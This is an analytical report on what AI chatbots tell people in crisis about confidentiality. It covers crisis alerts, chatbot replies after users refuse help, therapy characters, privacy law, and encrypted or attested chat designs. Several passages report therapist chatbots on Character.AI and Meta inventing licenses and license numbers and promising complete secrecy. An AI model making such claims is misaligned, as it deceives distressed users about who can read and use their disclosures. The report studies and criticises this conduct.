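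One reason for the difference is scale. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users, or about 1.2 million people a week, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The 988 network averaged roughly 110,000 calls, texts and chats a week between July 2022 and September 2025, for all kinds of distress. If OpenAI sent police to even 1% of those users, it would be sending them on 12,000 visits a week based on transcripts.

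### Why people turn to AI in a crisis

Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had used an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 mental health experts. People turned to AI because they couldn't get professional help, feared stigma, or didn't want to burden anyone. The experts thought human contact was essential in a crisis. The researchers, several of whom work at Microsoft, concluded that a chatbot should reduce the immediate danger and help the user become more ready to approach another person.

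The sample is small, mostly young and self-selected, so it can't show how common these motives are. But it does suggest why alerts are difficult. Someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid worrying his mother may stop confiding in it if he learns it could contact her. Trusted Contact at least lets him choose someone he is less reluctant to worry.

### What chatbots say after a user refuses help

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026). Each conversation began with one of 15 messages that clinicians had written, ranging from a wish not to wake up to a stated intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user refused it, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather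 keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after the first refusal in nearly every conversation, while Gemini 3.7 Flash typically continued through all ten. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

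A model that stops repeating a referral sooner isn't always worse. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked whether the user was safe in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but almost never asked about safety once the subject had changed. Another mention of a crisis line probably won't persuade a man who has already refused it nine times. He might say more if the chatbot asked what put him off, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked about obstacles to accepting it.

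The chatbots acknowledged their limits in an average of 35.5% of replies after a refusal. The researchers looked at limits compared with human help, which could range from lacking clinical training to being unable to call an ambulance. The share of replies telling the user specifically that the chatbot couldn't summon anyone may therefore be much lower. In four of the five pairs, the newer version acknowledged its limits less often.

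Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. After one refusal of help, Claude Opus 5 told the user, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about his safety, and a kind tone may keep him talking. But an ordinary chatbot responds only when he writes, so it won't detect that he has stopped because he lost consciousness.

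The researchers tested the models without the instructions and safety systems that companies add to their apps, and used a language model to classify the replies. A real person might have softened or explained their refusals, but the script never did. The results are good evidence of how the models tend to behave, but weaker evidence of what a user of the ChatGPT or Gemini app would see.

### Correcting two false impressions at once

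A man in crisis may wrongly believe that nobody will be told what he writes, and disclose things he would have kept from a company reviewer or his sister. Or he may wrongly believe that somebody will come, because the chatbot sounds concerned and he has heard that AI companies call the police. He could die waiting for help that nobody has sent.

Correcting only one of them makes the other more likely. "I can't contact anyone" is usually true of the model, but it suggests that the conversation is secret. "Our staff may read this and alert someone" is true of some companies, but it suggests that a rescue may be under way. An honest reply has to cover both, and it has to be short enough for someone in distress to take in:

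> I'm glad you told me. Are you in danger right now? If you might act on this tonight, please call 911, or call or text 988 to talk to a person. I can't call anyone for you or check that you're safe. The company's staff may read this chat and might contact someone, so I can't promise it stays private, but please don't wait for them.

An assistant that can place phone calls would need different wording, and so would one outside the United States. The company also has to give the model information about which alerts are switched on, since the model can't otherwise determine whether the man has a Trusted Contact. If he does, the assistant should name the contact and explain that she may get a message asking her to check on him, perhaps an hour later.

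If a suicidal user refuses to call 988, the assistant should ask why. If the user is afraid of the police, it would be wrong to say that they never come. The assistant could explain that counselors first try to agree on a plan with the caller, that most calls end without anyone being sent, and that counselors may send help without the caller's consent if they think the caller is about to die. Some people will decide not to call after hearing that, but they will at least know what calling involves. The assistant can then suggest a friend, a doctor or a line with a different policy.

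The 15-year-old needs a different warning, ideally before he says much about his father: "Your dad's account is linked to yours. If the company's staff think you're in serious danger, they may alert him, though they won't show him what you wrote. Would that be safe for you?" If he says no, the reviewers should see that before they contact anyone.

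## Chatbots that falsely promised confidentiality

Some chatbots have made the promise the woman asks for. When consumer groups tested Character.AI, a platform where people chat with characters other users have created, a chatbot posing as a therapist told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the line from a notice that state attorneys general filed after the company went bankrupt that October. By early December the company had chosen a buyer for the platform, and the deal included adult users' chats.

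### What the therapy characters claimed

Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio let users create a character by typing a name, a short description and perhaps a greeting. Each company's language model then writes the character's side of the conversation.

In April 2025, a reporter told an AI chatbot on Instagram that she was severely depressed. According to 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, the chatbot claimed to be a licensed psychologist, gave a made-up license number, and called everything they discussed "completely confidential".

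The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint which 21 other groups joined that June, describes a Meta character called "Therapyy". The character claimed licenses in Washington, New York, Maryland and then 33 other jurisdictions. It described the chat as "HIPAA compliant" and "Never shared with anyone, not even family or friends". HIPAA would not normally cover such a chat.

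Character.AI's most popular therapist chatbot, with 46 million interactions, told the tester that the only exception to confidentiality was a subpoena or other legal process. This leaves out the company, which could read the chat and use it without any legal process. A real therapist might say something close to the chatbot's answer, and the realistic exception probably makes it more misleading than a crude "I'll never tell", because it suggests that someone has thought about the limits.

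The invented licenses also make the claims of confidentiality more believable. A user who thinks she is talking to a licensed counselor has good reason to expect confidentiality, since a real counselor could lose the license for improperly sharing what she said.

### What the terms and warnings told users

Character.AI's privacy policy at the time let the company use messages to train models, develop products and market its services. Its terms also gave it a permanent license to use the conversations. Meta's policies let the company share the data it collected with third parties and use it for advertising.

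Both companies' terms prohibited using characters for professional advice. Yet after the Consumer Federation of America stopped using Character.AI, the company sent emails promoting ten therapist characters.

Both companies displayed warnings, which disappeared after the first few messages. Meta warned users that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate. Character.AI warned them that the therapist was "not a real person or licensed professional". More importantly for confidentiality, neither warning covered who could read the chat, so a user who believed Character.AI's warning could still think that her conversation was private.

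Character.AI also sent emails with the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message" that previewed part of the bot's reply. If her husband saw her inbox, he could learn that she was using a therapy bot and perhaps what she had discussed with it.

### How a model comes to promise secrecy

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples, in which therapists usually have licenses and tell clients that their sessions are confidential. If a platform instructs the model to play a therapist and a user asks about privacy, the model is likely to promise confidentiality, even if it has no information about the company's servers.

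*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, argues that the chatbots invented licenses because such claims were statistically plausible, even though they were false. It also argues that companies train models to keep users engaged, which favors answers people want to hear. This training could encourage promises of secrecy, since a reassured user has more reason to keep talking, but the editorial reports no experiment separating this effect from simple imitation.

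A model can't reliably find out on its own what happens to its chats. Its training data may include an old privacy policy, but the rules can change afterwards. For example, the training data for a ChatGPT model trained in early 2025 would not have included the May 2025 court order to keep deleted chats. The company has to supply the current facts with each conversation or give the model a way to look them up.

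Instructions alone may not stop a chatbot from making false claims about itself. The Consumer Federation of America created its own "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and described it as unlicensed. The character still claimed a North Carolina license and gave a license number that matched nobody in the state's register. Newer models probably follow such descriptions better, but a company should test the finished character before relying on its description.

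Questions about who can see a chat are predictable, so a company could make its chatbot safer by giving it a fixed answer to them. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports that Meta similarly changed its bots to answer requests for a licensed therapist with a script explaining that they were not licensed.

### The investigations and lawsuits

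The consumer groups sent their complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, and to attorneys general and licensing boards in every state. They asked for investigations of the chatbots' false claims about licenses and confidentiality.

In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton demanded documents from Meta and Character.AI. His office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) contrasts the chatbots' claims of confidentiality with terms that let the companies log conversations and use them for targeted advertising. Character.AI responded that its characters were fictional and carried disclaimers, according to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks*.

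The lawsuits of 2026 focus on harms other than false promises of confidentiality. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, mainly over child safety. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports the allegation that characters labeled "psychologists" and "therapists" gave minors mental health advice. Jones writes that Kentucky also alleges the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

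Pennsylvania sued a company in May over its chatbot character Emilie, described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". A state investigator told Emilie that he felt sad and empty. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), Emilie offered to assess whether medication could help and gave him an invalid Pennsylvania license number. The state accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license, which it can prove without showing that anyone was harmed. This kind of claim is therefore an efficient way to stop fake doctors, but it might not cover a chatbot that disclosed it had no license and still promised complete secrecy.

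### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The bots had promised confidentiality, but users' chats were put up for sale in the bankruptcy. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the proposed sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan.

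On December 2, Character.ai announced that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) objects to reports that the company is selling users' data to a data buyer. The company says the new owner will run the platform and needs the chat histories so that users can keep their conversations. It also promises that no data from under-18 accounts will transfer. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

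The company has a reasonable point about continuity, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. It has also argued that its privacy policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). But users who told a "therapist" chatbot about abuse because it promised to keep the secret never expected their chats to be sold. The new owner could at least ask these users whether they want their chats moved or deleted.

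### BetterHelp and the law of deception

Federal law already prohibits companies from deceiving consumers about privacy. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and it matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

BetterHelp, an online service that connects people with human therapists, asked new visitors about their mental health, including whether they had been in therapy before. At one point it assured them that their answers would stay private between them and their counselor. In a 2023 case, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had nevertheless sent user data to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo.

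According to the FTC, BetterHelp uploaded more than seven million email addresses to Facebook to target its advertising. BetterHelp hashed the addresses first, but Facebook matched the hashes against those of its own users' addresses and identified more than four million people. Facebook therefore learned that these people had shown an interest in counseling, so BetterHelp's promise of confidentiality was false even if its therapists disclosed nothing.

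The final order of July 2023 required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds. It also banned the company from sharing health data for advertising, and required it to get users' clear consent before most other sharing and to ask recipients to delete the data they had received. BetterHelp did not admit wrongdoing and said its advertising methods were standard in the industry.

A similar order against an AI company might also have to cover models trained on the chats. Jones points to FTC orders that required the photo app Everalbum and the weight-loss company WW International to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Deleting only the transcripts would leave such models in place, a problem that Crisis Text Line left unresolved when it asked Loris to delete its data.

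### Whether a chatbot's sentence is the company's claim

People at BetterHelp wrote the text on its website, but nobody at Meta wrote Therapyy's assurance that the chat was private. A court is therefore less certain to treat that assurance as Meta's own representation.

Therapyy's promise of confidentiality should probably count as Meta's own claim. The FTC's test concerns what a claim leads consumers to believe, and a person chatting with Therapyy cannot tell which words Meta's staff approved. Meta built the model, ran the service and could have corrected the answer. It also knew about the problem by June 2025, because four senators had written to it about "blatant deception" by its chatbots, as 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists* reported. The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case reached a similar conclusion about a chatbot's statement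 on fares.

The companies' best defense is that reasonable people understand the characters are fictional. This is fairly persuasive when a character claims to have gone to medical school, but much less so when it promises confidentiality, because whether a company keeps a chat is a fact about the real world. A user can know that her therapist is fictional and still sincerely ask whether anyone will read what she types.

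Companies might also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for other people's content. The Consumer Federation of America argues that the law shouldn't apply, because the people who create characters write only a few lines and don't control what the model says afterwards. Its trauma therapist character, which was supposed to be unlicensed, is good evidence for this. The argument would be weaker if a creator had typed "Everything here is confidential" as the character's greeting, because someone outside the company would have written the false claim.

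Free speech is another possible defense. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's death proceed against Character.AI, declining to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. The consumer groups overstate the ruling when they describe it as establishing that the First Amendment doesn't protect a chatbot's output. The parties later settled, so the court will not give a final answer in this case.

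In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven AI companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they use personal information from conversations with companion chatbots. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about their privacy policies, among other things. The FTC would also need to examine what the companies' assistants tell users, since an accurate privacy policy does little to help someone whose chatbot contradicts it.

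### What the state chatbot laws require

Several states have passed laws for chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. The main requirements in four of them, as enacted, are these.

| Law | In force | What users must be told | Rules on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, H.B. 452 (mental health chatbots) | May 7, 2025 | That it is an AI: before first use, after a week away, and when asked | No selling or sharing of identifiable health information or messages, with exceptions; no ads targeted using messages |
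| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 1, 2025 | Licensed therapists need written consent before AI records or transcribes a session | Communications with licensed therapists are confidential |
| New York, AI companion law | November 5, 2025 | That it is not human: at the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours | None specific to chats |
| California, S.B. 243 (companion chatbots) | January 1, 2026 | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; known minors get reminders every three hours | None specific to chats |
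| California, A.B. 489 (health care titles) | January 1, 2026 | AI may not imply that it has a health care license | None |

None of these laws requires a chatbot to state the limits of confidentiality. The reminders that it is not human don't explain those limits, and they could make things worse if a user concludes that nobody is listening.

Utah law comes closest to dealing with the problem because it restricts what the company can do with the messages. A therapy bot there could truthfully tell a user that the law generally prohibits the company from selling her chat, but it couldn't call the chat confidential without explaining that the company's staff may read it and that a court may demand it.

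Illinois goes further than the others by prohibiting companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A ban should remove many of the characters most likely to make false promises. However, people can still confide in a general assistant or ask it to act like a therapist, and a ban on therapy products doesn't specify how that assistant should answer questions about secrecy.

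*Governing AI in Mental Health*, by Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, reviewed state bills introduced between January 2022 and May 2025 and found 143 that could affect AI used for mental health. Of these, 96 dealt with disclosure or consent and 77 with data protection, though only 20 of the 143 had become law. The counts don't measure how strong the rules were. A bill could fall into both categories by requiring a chatbot to identify itself as AI and a company to encrypt its records, without requiring anyone to tell users who can read those records.

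New York could fix this by adding a sentence such as "The company keeps this chat, and its staff may read it" to the notice it already requires. Companies that don't keep or read chats could say so instead, which would give them a small commercial advantage for protecting people better.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about honesty

The companies behind general assistants have written rules that should prevent false promises. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, tells them not to lie. Its 2025 versions also count deliberately withholding information as lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies and prohibits creating a false impression through technically true statements.

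These rules cover the promise "I won't tell anyone" well, even when it is true of the model itself. Under OpenAI's rule, the model's failure to mention that the company can access the chat would matter. Under Anthropic's rule, the promise would not be excused because it was literally true.

The two documents are less specific on privacy. OpenAI commits to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI, and the Model Spec restricts what a model may reveal about other people. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to individual privacy and not to help a business collect users' data illegally. Neither document covers how the assistant should respond when someone asks it to keep a secret, so the model has to work out an answer from the general rules on honesty.

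Role-play makes this harder. Anthropic's honesty rules apply to sincere statements, so Claude isn't lying when it plays a pirate at a user's request. But suppose a user asks Claude to play her therapist and then, mid-session, asks, "This stays between us, right?" She may be continuing the scene, or she may really want to know. Claude should step out of the role and answer truthfully, because interrupting the role-play does much less harm than misleading her about who can read what she says.

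Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model can fail to do so. They don't give users an enforceable right to an honest answer. But if a company published a rule against misleading users and then ignored evidence that its assistant routinely promised secrecy, a regulator might well cite that rule against the company.

### Testing what assistants promise

The Consumer Federation of America included one ChatGPT transcript in its complaint for comparison and reported that ChatGPT did not claim a psychiatric license or promise confidentiality. This suggests that the therapy bots' behavior was avoidable. But one conversation from 2025 can't show how often ChatGPT would have done either, and it is weak evidence of how assistants behave in late 2026.

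*Empty Commitments* offers only indirect evidence too, because it tested promises of later action rather than promises of secrecy.

A useful test would send each assistant the woman's message, "Promise you won't tell anyone. My husband hits me," many times and with different wording. Some versions should ask the assistant to play a therapist, and others should follow a careful first answer with "But nobody will actually read this, will they?" The testers should use the companies' real apps, since those may include privacy instructions that the model alone lacks. They could compare each answer with the company's terms on the day of the test, and count answers that don't mention human review as well as those that promise complete secrecy.

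## AI systems built so that the company cannot read the chat

An AI company could promise much more confidentiality if it had no way to read its users' chats. It can run the model on the user's device, encrypt the chat history so that only the user can unlock it, or process messages inside hardware that prevents its staff from reading them. The standard ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps do none of these things, but Apple, Meta and two smaller companies each offer at least one of these protections.

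### Models on the user's own device

A language model is a large file of numbers and a program that calculates with them. If a woman whose husband hits her has both on her laptop, the model can answer her without sending her message anywhere, so no company has a copy to read or hand over. She can check that the model runs on the laptop by turning off the internet, though the app could still upload a copy of the chat when she reconnects.

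Phones and laptops can run only fairly small models. Apple handles simpler tasks on the device and sends harder ones to servers, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026). Small models may also be less reliable in a crisis, since small models made far more false promises than a frontier model in *Empty Commitments*. Without an internet connection, a model cannot check which shelters have a bed available that night.

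### Encrypted chat history

An app can encrypt each conversation on the user's device before uploading it, so that the company stores only scrambled text. Confer, a chatbot from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, derives the encryption key from a passkey, a login credential that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Lumo, which the Swiss email company Proton launched in July 2025, also encrypts saved chats so that Proton cannot open them.

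If the key exists only on a phone, a user who loses the phone can also lose the chats. Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026) describes a solution for message backups. Meta keeps the keys in tamper-resistant devices that it says it cannot open, and it has promised to publish evidence that it has set up each new group of devices securely.

Encrypting the chat history doesn't protect a message while the model is answering it, because an ordinary language model needs readable text. At launch, Lumo decrypted messages on servers that Proton controlled, and Proton promised to keep no logs. A court can sometimes override such a policy. In 2021, Swiss authorities ordered Proton's email service to start recording an activist's IP address, and it complied.

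### Protected hardware, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor seals off from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. Meta uses these environments in Private Processing, a system it first built for WhatsApp features such as message summaries. In May 2026, Meta began offering Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its Meta AI assistant through the same system.

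Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains the design. If the woman typed her message into an Incognito Chat, this is roughly what would happen:

1. Her phone obtains a credential proving that it runs the real WhatsApp app without identifying her. It contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides her IP address while Meta's system chooses a server. Someone inside Meta therefore can't easily steer her to a server he has tampered with.
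2. The server creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected environment. Its AMD processor signs a statement that covers the public key, hashes of the software on the server, and a random number that her phone has just sent. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Her phone checks the signature against an AMD key built into the app. It also checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has recorded the software in a log, and that Meta has not withdrawn that version. If a check fails, the phone should send nothing.
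4. The phone encrypts her message so that only that server can read it.
5. The server decrypts the message in isolated memory, and the model writes a reply. Other models may classify the message, but Meta designed the system so that it can't see their verdicts or infer them from the amount of data traffic.
6. The server encrypts the reply, sends it back and discards the text without writing it to storage. When she sends another message, her phone has to send the earlier conversation again.

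The random number stops a dishonest server from reusing an old attestation. Because the attestation also covers the public key, an impostor cannot fool her phone by pairing a genuine server's attestation with the impostor's own key.

An attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to inspect that software for leaks. In 2024, Apple promised to publish every version of the software its servers use, which the programmer Willison (2024) thought was one of the most impressive parts of Apple's design. Meta releases its programs only to "eligible researchers" and keeps the models and their instructions private.

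### Whom the user still has to trust

The woman still has to trust Meta, because it writes the app that performs the checks. Meta could release a version of WhatsApp that secretly copies her message before encrypting it. Researchers can examine the app for this, but she can't do that herself.

She also depends on the chip makers. Her phone uses AMD's signature to check that the server is genuine, so Meta's analysis excludes any attack that needs help from its hardware suppliers.

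The log is meant to stop Meta from secretly running different software. But TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that when the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May, 30 had only one entry and 10 had none. There should have been more, because Meta says it updates the servers' basic software every week, and each update should add an entry. The finding suggests that outsiders could not yet check the system as Meta had described, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

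Meta has paid for independent audits. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reviewed the design and the code. The firm checked Meta's fixes twice before finishing its report that August. NCC Group (2025) assessed the message summary feature, mostly by reading source code, and cautioned that no such review could be exhaustive. Both firms finished about nine months before Incognito Chat appeared, so their reports are better evidence about the underlying system than about the chat.

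The hardware has known weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that researchers have bypassed such hardware protections in some circumstances, that the memory on its Nvidia graphics chips is not encrypted, and that data may also travel unencrypted between those chips. It relies partly on the difficulty of tapping such fast connections. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's protections. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. Most criminals lack that access, but Meta, the party the hardware is supposed to keep out, owns the data centers.

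Apple's newer design does more to guard against compromised hardware. In June 2026, the company extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for private AI processing, to Google's data centers. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent suppliers, so a single compromised supplier shouldn't be able to fool a user's device. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the hardware, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed. But Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so the earliest users of the new servers did not have all of them.

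An attack on the hardware is unlikely to harm the woman, because it would take skill and access to a data center, and the attacker would have trouble picking out her message. Her husband is a greater danger because he needs only her PIN to read it.

### What the systems offer in late 2026

| | Protection while the model answers | Saved history |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Protected servers, some of them in Google's data centers | None kept on those servers |
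| Meta Incognito Chat | Protected servers | None; the chat disappears when the session ends |
| Confer | Protected servers | Encrypted with a key from the user's passkey |
| Lumo (at launch) | Proton's policy of keeping no logs | Encrypted so that Proton cannot read it |

Private Cloud Compute runs automatically in the background of Apple's own AI features, while Incognito Chat is a separate mode that people have to find and open. In August, Meta's website still described Incognito Chat as rolling out over the coming months. It handled only text at launch. *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private* reports that WhatsApp might later let people keep some conversations.

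Confer's free version allowed 20 messages a day at launch, and the paid version cost about $35 a month, according to a Privacy Guides forum discussion titled *Confer*. One participant complained that people could sign in only with a Google account. A husband who can open his wife's Google account could see that she had connected it to Confer.

Meta's other AI products work differently. *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (Proton, 2025) says that Meta has used ordinary conversations with Meta AI to target advertising since December 2025, though Proton sells a competing assistant. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that people should have a "fully private mode" for AI agents. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reported the next month that Muse, Meta's new personal agent, did not yet have such an option, and that its default settings allowed training on what people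 told it. A woman who has heard that Meta can't read AI chats might easily confide in a Meta product whose chats the company can read.

### Temporary chats and zero-retention contracts

A temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini looks much like Incognito Chat, since both disappear from the screen. But the operators of ordinary chatbots can still read the messages on their servers, as Heise's *Confer* points out. They only promise to delete them, and a court order suspended OpenAI's promise in 2025.

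Zero-retention contracts are stronger, and that order did not cover customers who had them. But OpenAI still receives these customers' text in readable form, and they depend on OpenAI to keep discarding it. With protected hardware, a company would have to change the software to start recording chats. If the log works and researchers watch it, they should be able to notice the change.

A company that discards every chat also cannot train models on those chats. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) makes this point about Apple, whose promise to retain nothing can be true only if its servers answer requests and do not train models. TechRepublic notes that Meta's announcement of Incognito Chat gives no separate policy on training. The technical paper is more reassuring because it describes servers that keep nothing, which leaves no chats to train on later.

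### Testing Incognito Chat with the woman's message

Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "no one", including Meta, can read an Incognito Chat. If the system works as designed, a husband's lawyer who subpoenaed Meta would get none of his wife's messages. No reviewer could read about any violence she described, and Meta couldn't choose to report her to the police over what she wrote. This is far more than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can truthfully promise in an ordinary chat.

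The claim that no one can read the chat is too broad. If a woman asks for a nearby shelter, Meta's model may search the web. It then sends Meta up to five readable queries per message, each up to 100 characters long, and Meta passes them to a search company. Meta doesn't attach her identity, but a query such as "shelter for wife of firefighter" followed by the name of a small town could give her away. She can see the queries and turn search off. Outside researchers can't check what the model is told to leave out of its queries, because Meta keeps the model's instructions private.

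WhatsApp can see that an account has used Incognito Chat, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). A subpoena might therefore reveal that someone used it, but not what they wrote.

Her husband is less likely to see this chat than an ordinary one, because closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and erases it. Encryption does not protect her if he takes the phone while she is typing or has installed a keylogger. Confer and Lumo keep a history, so he could also read old chats there if he can unlock them.

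A court can seek the chats from the user instead of the company. If a woman has saved chats in Confer or Lumo, a judge could order her to hand them over, since she has the key. Incognito Chat leaves her nothing to hand over unless she took screenshots, but her abuser's lawyer could still ask her under oath what she wrote.

A government can also demand that a company change the design. In early 2025, the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K.* discussed a secret British order that reportedly required Apple to create a way into users' encrypted backups worldwide. Apple stopped offering the encryption to new users in Britain that February. People there at least learned that they had lost the protection, which is better than a secret weakness. A company that offers private AI chats should likewise promise to withdraw them openly if it can no longer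 keep them private.

### What a company can no longer notice

The main objection to these designs is that they prevent the company from reading a killer's chat as well as the woman's. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call Incognito Chat the most significant structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years. The Cross-Border Data Forum's summary of their paper describes the drawback as "cannot read, cannot moderate".

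Chats that the company cannot read could leave potential victims at greater risk, and Darren Zhou's former girlfriend is the clearest example. OpenAI could not have reported his plan to murder her if he had described it in such a chat. However, the Tumbler Ridge case showed that a company may read a threat and still not report it.

Families could also lose evidence. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey University, supports private AI chats but worries that nobody could hold the company accountable for the chatbot's answers, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. If a chat contributed to someone's suicide, neither the family nor Meta could retrieve it. An ordinary ChatGPT log, which an Incognito Chat would not have left, showed the journalist Laura Reiley what her daughter had told the chatbot before dying by suicide. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's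 ChatGPT Log*, Reiley tells Hepburn that she learned of the log only because her daughter's best friend thought to look for it.

This loss of evidence also suits the company. Christakis and Swire discuss the principle of "no knowledge, no liability", which would appeal to a company facing lawsuits over its chatbot's answers. Regulators could reduce the problem by testing private chatbots with scripted crises, as Nepal and colleagues did with ordinary models, because that requires no access to real conversations.

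In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz thinks Meta was right to make human safety review harder in exchange for confidentiality. He has a good case for adults who are a danger only to themselves, since many of them would confide less in a monitored chatbot. His position is harder to accept in a case like Zhou's, because the person who bears the risk has not chosen it.

### Help that does not need a human reader

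Software can still check for danger in a chat that the company cannot read. A small model on the phone, or one inside the protected server, could detect that a man is describing a suicide plan and put a button on his screen that calls 988. Nothing about him would leave the device unless he pressed the button.

Letting the same software alert the police automatically would be a mistake. Most of its alarms would be false, and nobody could filter those out without reading the chats. A secret alert would also break the promise in substance, even if it contained none of the user's words.

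Alerts that the user sets up in advance are much easier to justify. OpenAI's Trusted Contact relies on reviewers who read the conversation, but an app could do something similar without them. The user would choose a friend and agree to let his phone send her a request to check on him if the software detects serious danger. Without reviewers, she would get more false alarms, but a needless call from a friend does little harm. A button could also let the user send selected messages to a crisis counselor, which would work like a release.

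The chatbot's reply matters most when nobody else can see the conversation. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that Incognito Chat steers people toward helpful information if it can, then refuses to answer, and eventually stops responding (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). That is sensible when someone keeps asking how to make a bomb, but it could be dangerous for a suicidal man, who may have told no one else. The chatbot should refuse to discuss suicide methods but keep talking to him and asking whether he is safe.

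Chats that the company can't read require more caution when the user is a teenager. Chan reports that people must confirm their age because Meta doesn't allow users under 13, but this check wouldn't exclude a 15-year-old. Parents who rely on alerts about self-harm would get none from such a chat. Companies could reasonably limit these chats to adults until their apps let teenagers name a trusted adult to alert.

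None of this would have protected Zhou's former girlfriend, because Zhou would have had to set up an alert about himself, which he was very unlikely to do. A careful planner can already avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on his own computer, but Zhou described his plan to ChatGPT using an ordinary account. If private chats are an option and not the default, companies can still catch some people like him.

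The drawback of a chat the company cannot read is that the user has to know it exists. When a woman asks the assistant to promise secrecy, it could offer to move the conversation to such a chat before she says more, and explain that her husband could still read it on her phone. The assistant shouldn't make that offer to someone who has just described a plan to kill his girlfriend.

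## What people expect, and how they react when told the limits

Interviews and surveys suggest that many users have only a vague idea of who can read their AI chats, and that some wrongly believe the law protects them. Someone who assumes that every AI chat is private has no reason to look for a more private one. Older studies of doctors, survey researchers and domestic violence services give some idea of how people react when told the limits of confidentiality.

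### What users believe

In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material so that they wouldn't mainly attract people who already worried about it.

Seven of the 21 participants believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their chats. One woman had always signed confidentiality papers with her therapists but had never done so with ChatGPT. She assumed the same terms were in "what I click to agree and submit", but the terms she accepted let the company read and share her chats.

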